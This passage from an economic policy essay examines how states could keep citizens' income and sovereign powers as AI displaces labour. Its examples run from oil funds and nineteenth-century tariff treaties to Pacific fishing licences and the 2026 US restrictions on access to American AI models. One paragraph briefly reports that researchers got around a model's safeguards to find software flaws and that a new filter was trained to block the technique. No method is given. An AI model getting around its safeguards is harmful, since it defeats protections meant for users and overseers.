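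Kaznacheev objects that yearly decisions by lawmakers bring back the political discretion that the fund's founders tried to exclude. A constitution could instead guarantee citizens a fixed share of the yearly draw. That would be especially valuable to people with no other income, but it would force the state to find other money for hospitals if the draw fell. A fixed amount of money would be a poor guarantee because inflation can erode it. In 2010 Iran replaced some of its fuel subsidies with a payment to almost everyone, worth about $45 a month at first. Ten years later inflation had cut its value to less than $3 at market exchange rates.

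A government can also break a promise to outsiders. To get World Bank support for an oil pipeline, Chad passed a law in 1999 that reserved most of the revenue for purposes such as health and education, and set some aside for future generations. Once the oil was flowing, the government rewrote the law to abolish the savings fund and allow more spending on security. The World Bank suspended its loans, but Chad now had enough oil revenue to manage without them. It repaid the pipeline loans in 2008, and the arrangement ended.

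Some economists propose paying all the rents to citizens and then taxing some of the money back. Suppose a state receives $1,000 of AI income per person. It could keep $300 for public services and pay out $700, or it could pay out $1,000 and collect a $300 tax. Each person ends up with $700 either way, but in the second case people see what the government takes and may watch it more closely.

Evidence for this effect is mixed. In an experiment in Indonesia, the political scientist Laura Paler led some people to think of their local government's money as coming from taxes and others as a windfall. Those who thought about taxes were more willing to monitor the government and act against it. But in experiments in Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues found that people demanded as much accountability for oil money and foreign aid as for taxes. Paying citizens first also gives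 them little leverage if the state can deduct the tax before the money arrives. They would have more leverage if they held the shares themselves and could refuse to pay the tax.

*Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it. A ruler who makes only token payments to keep the peace may therefore provoke violence. Payments made directly to people prevent conflict most effectively.

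Rules like these work only if someone can enforce them. Masi et al. (2024) find that income from resources such as oil and minerals weakens a state's ability to collect taxes, but not where other institutions can restrain the executive. Drago and Laine cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti with a similar result for democracy. Most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. A country that wants to guarantee its citizens a share of AI income would do best to do so while most voters still earn wages, its courts are independent, and a general strike can still disrupt the economy.

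## Can a state keep these powers against stronger states?

A constitution may stop a country's own rulers from cutting payments to its citizens, but it cannot stop a foreign government from blocking the money. A state can remain independent and still lose the use of its sovereign tools, as China and Japan did when they lost control of their tariffs in the nineteenth century.

### Tariffs fixed by treaty

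After Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, treaties signed in 1842 and 1843 led to a fixed schedule of Chinese import duties, at about 5% of the value of most goods. Other powers soon obtained similar treaties, so China needed all of them to agree before it could raise a duty. Most duties were fixed amounts per unit, so as prices rose, they fell as a share of the goods' value. A duty of one silver tael on a bale of cloth worth 20 taels is 5%, but if the price rises to 30 taels, it is 3.3%.

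Foreign officials also ran China's customs service from the 1850s. They collected duties honestly and the revenue grew, but China had to pledge more and more of it to foreign lenders and to the indemnity it owed after the Boxer Uprising of 1900. From the 1911 revolution onward, the revenue went into foreign banks, and the government received what was left after the creditors took their share.

Japan's trade treaties of 1858 allowed duties of 20% on many imports. Western warships gathered near Osaka in 1865 to press for better terms, and the next year Japan accepted a limit of about 5%. In 1873 its new government introduced a tax the treaties did not cover, a yearly charge of 3% on the assessed value of land. This tax supplied most of the government's tax revenue for years and helped pay for schools, an army and model factories.

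Japan rewrote its laws along Western lines to win better treaties. In 1894 Britain, which saw a useful partner in a stronger Japan, agreed to give up its special courts there and allow some higher duties. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911, 45 years after it had accepted the 5% limit. China waited about 85 years for the same control. The United States recognized China's right to set tariffs in 1928, once the Nationalists had reunited most of the country, and Japan was the last major power to follow, in 1930. By the mid-1930s China's average duty was above 25%.

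Low tariffs did not necessarily make either population poorer, and Bernhofen and Brown's estimates suggest that Japan gained from opening to trade. But both governments lost revenue and the ability to change policy. They regained that ability by becoming harder to coerce, which required soldiers, taxpayers and industrial workers. A state whose people had lost their economic and military value might not be able to do the same.

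Today's trade agreements can limit taxes too. Some ban duties on electronic transmissions, for example. Governments sign these agreements without being threatened by warships, usually get something in return, and can often withdraw. But an importing state that promised never to tax foreign AI might find the promise hard to break once its hospitals depended on the supplier.

### Frozen reserves

A stronger state can interfere with money held abroad even more easily than with a tariff. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half. Russia still owned the assets but could not spend them. The EU later began sending Ukraine much of the income they earned.

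Russia could still sell oil and tax its workers. Afghanistan had much less other income when the Taliban took power in August 2021 and the United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves in New York, roughly $175 per Afghan. The US government later moved half of the money to a fund in Switzerland that the Taliban do not control, and held back the rest while families of victims of the September 11 attacks pursued claims to it.

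Both freezes show how little legal ownership helps when another government controls the bank. They were responses to a seizure of territory or power, however, so they do not show that the United States would freeze the assets of any state that taxed its companies. The UN Security Council also froze the assets of Libya's sovereign wealth fund in 2011 to stop Muammar Gaddafi from using them, and most were still frozen more than a decade after his death.

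A freeze would stop the income of a population that lived on such a fund. Norway's fund could provide about $17,500 a year per person, and nearly all of that depends on foreign companies, banks and courts. A country in that position could spread its assets among rival jurisdictions and keep a year's supply of food, fuel and medicine at home. It could also invest more at home, but its income would then depend more on its own economy, and its rulers could take the money more easily.

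### Pacific islands and the value of a passport

Some small states already earn little from the labor their people sell at home. In 1985 Geoff Bertram and Ray Watters described several Pacific islands as MIRAB economies, short for migration, remittances, aid and bureaucracy. Some family members work abroad and send money home, while foreign aid helps pay for public jobs on the islands. In Tonga, remittances are more than 40% of GDP, or about $2,000 per resident a year.

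That income would be among the first to disappear under transformative AI. It is still wages that Tongans earn by picking fruit in Australia or looking after old people in New Zealand, and it would end if robots took over the work. Aid and the public jobs it supports might continue, but only for as long as donors wanted to pay.

The right to settle in another country could be worth more than a job there. People from Niue are New Zealand citizens. About 1,700 people live on the island, and around 30,000 people of Niuean descent live in New Zealand. If New Zealand paid a basic income to its resident citizens, a Niuean who moved there could claim it even if nobody would hire her. Tongans have no automatic right to settle in New Zealand, so if employers there no longer needed their labor, they could lose both their wages and New Zealand's reason to admit them.

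### Tuna licenses

Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its shores. This area can be enormous for a country of scattered atolls, but the right did not at first guarantee that others would pay to fish there. The United States held that no country could own tuna, which swim from one zone to another. When Solomon Islands seized an American tuna boat in 1984, the United States banned fish imports from the country.

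Kiribati then sold fishing rights to the Soviet Union in 1985. Pacific states had not been able to get the United States to pay for access to their waters through their legal claim alone, but it did not want Soviet ships in the region, and in 1987 it signed a treaty that gave them about $12 million a year.

Eight countries sell much of this access jointly under the Nauru Agreement of 1982. They limit the number of days large net-fishing boats may fish, divide the days among themselves, and charge at least $8,000 a day. If a boat catches 30 tonnes in a day, worth $1,500 a tonne, the minimum fee is 18% of the catch's value. Without a minimum, a fleet could get the countries to undercut each other until it paid almost nothing. The group's annual revenue grew from about $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million. In Kiribati, fishing fees have brought in roughly $1,000 per resident in good years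 and supplied most of the government's revenue.

This income has a good chance of surviving automation because the islanders sell access to fish rather than their own work. Robot crews could increase it. If automation cut a boat's other costs by $5,000 a day, competing fleets could afford to bid up to $5,000 more for the license. But warmer water is likely to push tuna eastward, out of the islands' zones and into the high seas. The islands also rely on Australia and other friendly countries for much of their patrolling, so they would struggle to defend their zones from a powerful state that stopped recognizing those zones.

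### Location and names

The United States pays Palau, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia under agreements called Compacts of Free Association. It can keep other countries' armed forces out of their territory and waters, and it tests missiles at Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. In 2024 Congress approved $7.1 billion for the three countries and related services over 20 years. Palau's share averages about $2,500 a year per resident, and the Marshall Islands' share about $2,700. Citizens of all three countries can also live and work in the United States without a visa.

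Like the tuna fees, these payments do not depend on anyone's labor. The package costs about $355 million a year, a trivial sum for the US government, and an AI boom would make it easier to afford. But the United States pays because it fears China might gain a foothold in the islands. If either country became so dominant that the islands' location stopped mattering, the payments could end at the next renewal.

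Anguilla has been luckier. The Caribbean island of about 16,000 people owns the internet ending .ai, which it received in the 1990s because its two-letter country code is AI. Businesses pay around $70 a year for each name. In 2024 this brought the government about $39 million, almost a quarter of its revenue and roughly $2,400 per resident. Anguilla is a British territory, so it did not need full sovereignty to collect the money.

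The AI boom increased this income, but transformative AI could also end it. Companies pay for the names to advertise that they use AI, and they may stop once AI is as ordinary as electricity. Web addresses may also matter less if people use AI agents to find things online.

Each of these incomes is less than half of the $15 a day that the cleaner in the opening example needed, and they look large only because so few people share them. If Nigeria's 230 million people shared all the revenue from the Nauru Agreement, each would get about $2 a year.

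Nauru itself shows how a state can run out of things to sell. After independence in 1968, it took over its phosphate mines and for a time had one of the world's highest incomes per person. Its leaders then squandered the trust fund (see the discussion of public ownership), and mining left about four-fifths of the island too rugged to farm. Nauruans lost their income and much of the land they could have lived off.

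Nauru's government turned to selling its legal powers. It licensed hundreds of offshore banks in the 1990s, then shut them down after the United States labeled Nauru a money-laundering concern. It has switched diplomatic recognition between Taiwan and China more than once, and Australia pays it to hold asylum seekers. Nauru remains a sovereign state, but under a treaty signed in December 2024, it must get Australia's agreement before it makes security arrangements with other countries. In return, it receives A$140 million over five years, about A$2,300 per resident a year.

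### The 2026 restrictions on American AI

A country that relies on foreign AI gives the supplier's government a new way to pressure it. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

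The dispute was about cybersecurity. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. On June 26, the government let some US organizations return to Mythos 5, while foreign partners were still waiting. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique.

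Accounts of the episode often conflate this order with an executive order that Donald Trump signed ten days earlier. The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the US government access to models up to 30 days before "other trusted partners". It rules out using that arrangement to create a mandatory license, and it does not mention foreign customers. Leicht describes it in stronger terms than the text supports, as giving the government exclusive access to new models for up to 30 days before their public release.

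In practice, the government's influence seems to have gone further than the text. Two unnamed sources cited by CNBC said in July that officials were deciding which companies got the newest models, but a White House official denied that the White House approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In September, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). By October, it had dropped its request that the companies withhold the models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Conner noted on October 13 that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear whether it would restrict sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open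 Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

These restrictions were short or partial, and there is no sign that the United States used them to win concessions on tax or trade. But it has threatened tariffs over digital services taxes, and a threat to switch off a country's AI could be more frightening. A finance minister who wanted to tax AI companies to pay for pensions would have to consider what would happen if the models running the pension office stopped working.

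### Leicht's $500 billion project

The safest protection against losing access to foreign AI would be to build an equally good model. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the June shutdown, estimates that this would cost a group of allied middle powers about $500 billion over four years. Leicht warns that the figures are rough.

- About $275–300 billion would buy three million advanced chips and the data centers to run them.
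- Staff would cost about $65 billion, because the project would have to hire researchers away from American companies.
- About $25 billion would buy up existing AI companies in the member countries, and another $25 billion would pay for computing power until the data centers were ready.
- Some $80 billion would go to households, regions and industries that might otherwise turn against the project, for instance through lower electricity prices.
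- Power supplies and access to foreign AI agents would account for most of the rest.

The most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, and Britain, Japan and South Korea would be welcome to join later. For the first three, $500 billion is about $960 per resident, or $240 a year over four years. The governments would own much of the resulting company, so if it succeeded they would have an asset that could help support their people. Leicht compares this stake to a volatile and badly diversified sovereign wealth fund.

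The plan still depends on American chips. If the United States refused to sell them, the coalition would withhold products that American chip companies need, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips. Leicht hopes that the chip designer Nvidia would then lobby Washington on the coalition's behalf. Members would also have to commit their money irreversibly, because the United States could offer any one of them a separate deal.

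Even $500 billion may not be enough. That is $125 billion a year, while Brookings expects five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026. Much of that spending serves existing customers, whom the project would not have at first, so the gap in research spending would be smaller. But the coalition would also start with less experience. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the leaders and finds that Europe hosted only 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.

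Leicht does not expect governments to attempt the project, and opposes a cheaper version that would always trail the leaders. In one reply, *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but worries that it could be used to argue for doing nothing. The project would also need about as much money as a basic income of $240 a year, and if it failed, a population without wages would be left without the money or the model.

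### Trading for access

Leicht's preferred strategy is to make American companies want to keep a country connected. AI companies are short of computing capacity, so a country can offer them a site and electricity in return for a promise to sell local businesses the same models that American customers get. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggests that a gigawatt of capacity, ready within one to two years, might be enough. Speed matters more than cheap power because an American data center loses more money from a year's delay than from a doubling of its electricity price, according to calculations by the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

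Leicht would rather see countries make these deals with companies than with the US government, which can reopen them over something unrelated. In December 2025, for example, American negotiators brought food standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. A company that has built a data center abroad has its own reason to ask Washington not to restrict that country's access. Countries with other things to offer, such as military bases or essential chip equipment, might get a promise of access without building anything.

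A promise of equal access would not have helped in June, because Americans lost Fable 5 too. It would also probably not cover the most sensitive models. Leicht expects that countries will have to meet American security standards and limit their ties to China to get access to those. Chatham House cites the United Arab Emirates as a country that bargained well for its place in the American system, but warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change.

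If the country gives a one-gigawatt data center cheap power in exchange for access to models, it forgoes the $175 million a year it could have charged in the earlier example. Its displaced workers then gain only if the state taxes the businesses that use the better AI, so a government should be careful not to promise low taxes in the same deal.

### Open-weight models and rival suppliers

All of this matters less if a country can get a nearly equivalent model elsewhere. Leicht says Chinese developers and France's Mistral try, with varying success, to stay a few months behind the leaders. Some publish their models for anyone to download, and Chatham House points out that a government can adapt several such models to its own language without depending on one supplier. The gap may be wider for the most sensitive work, because American companies reserve models such as Mythos 5 for selected partners.

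The harm from using older AI depends on how fast AI improves and what it is used for. Suppose progress cuts the cost of a task by 40% a year. A firm with a three-month-old model then pays about 14% more than a rival with the newest one, and a firm with a year-old model pays 67% more. Those higher costs could ruin an exporter, but a clinic that reads X-rays with last year's model still treats its patients as well as it did last year. Leicht is right that this reasoning fails in war and cyberdefense, where a country needs to match its opponent's AI.

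Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. A government that has downloaded the weights and owns the chips to run them cannot lose the model overnight. In *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, Cody (2026) sees the June reversal as evidence that a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. That may be part of the reason for the reversal, but Washington also got the stronger safeguards it wanted, so the episode is weak evidence that competition forced it to give in.

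A supplier's government could cut off a small state's access to the leading AI models for a few weeks, or threaten to. That threat would be much weaker if the state had an older model that could keep benefits offices and hospitals running. The state would not have to build the model, only test it, keep staff who could operate it, and have enough computing power for essential services. Leicht argues that a model that trails the leaders solves no problem, because it would not be good enough if the United States restricted access to the best models, and a country could buy the best if it did not. This argument overlooks temporary cutoffs, which may matter most to a small state.

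Competition between the United States and China could also help importing states, much as Soviet interest in its tuna once helped Kiribati. A country that can credibly switch suppliers can ask for better prices and perhaps a tax on sales. But it may not be able to count on free Chinese models forever. Leicht sees Chinese companies moving away from publishing their models and expects the rising cost of computing to make it harder for trailing companies to keep up.

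The chip supply chain gives some states leverage over stronger ones. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. China used a similar position in rare-earth minerals in October 2025, when it announced sweeping controls on their export. Within weeks, the United States agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend a new export rule, and China suspended its controls.

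The Netherlands has less freedom than its monopoly suggests. Under American pressure, it has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, and those machines contain American parts that Washington could withhold. If the Netherlands stopped sales, the effect would also be delayed, because existing factories would keep making chips. The United States could cut off access to an online AI model the same day. Even a state with a strong position in the supply chain therefore needs its own computers and a model it can run without permission, to get through the months before its pressure takes effect.
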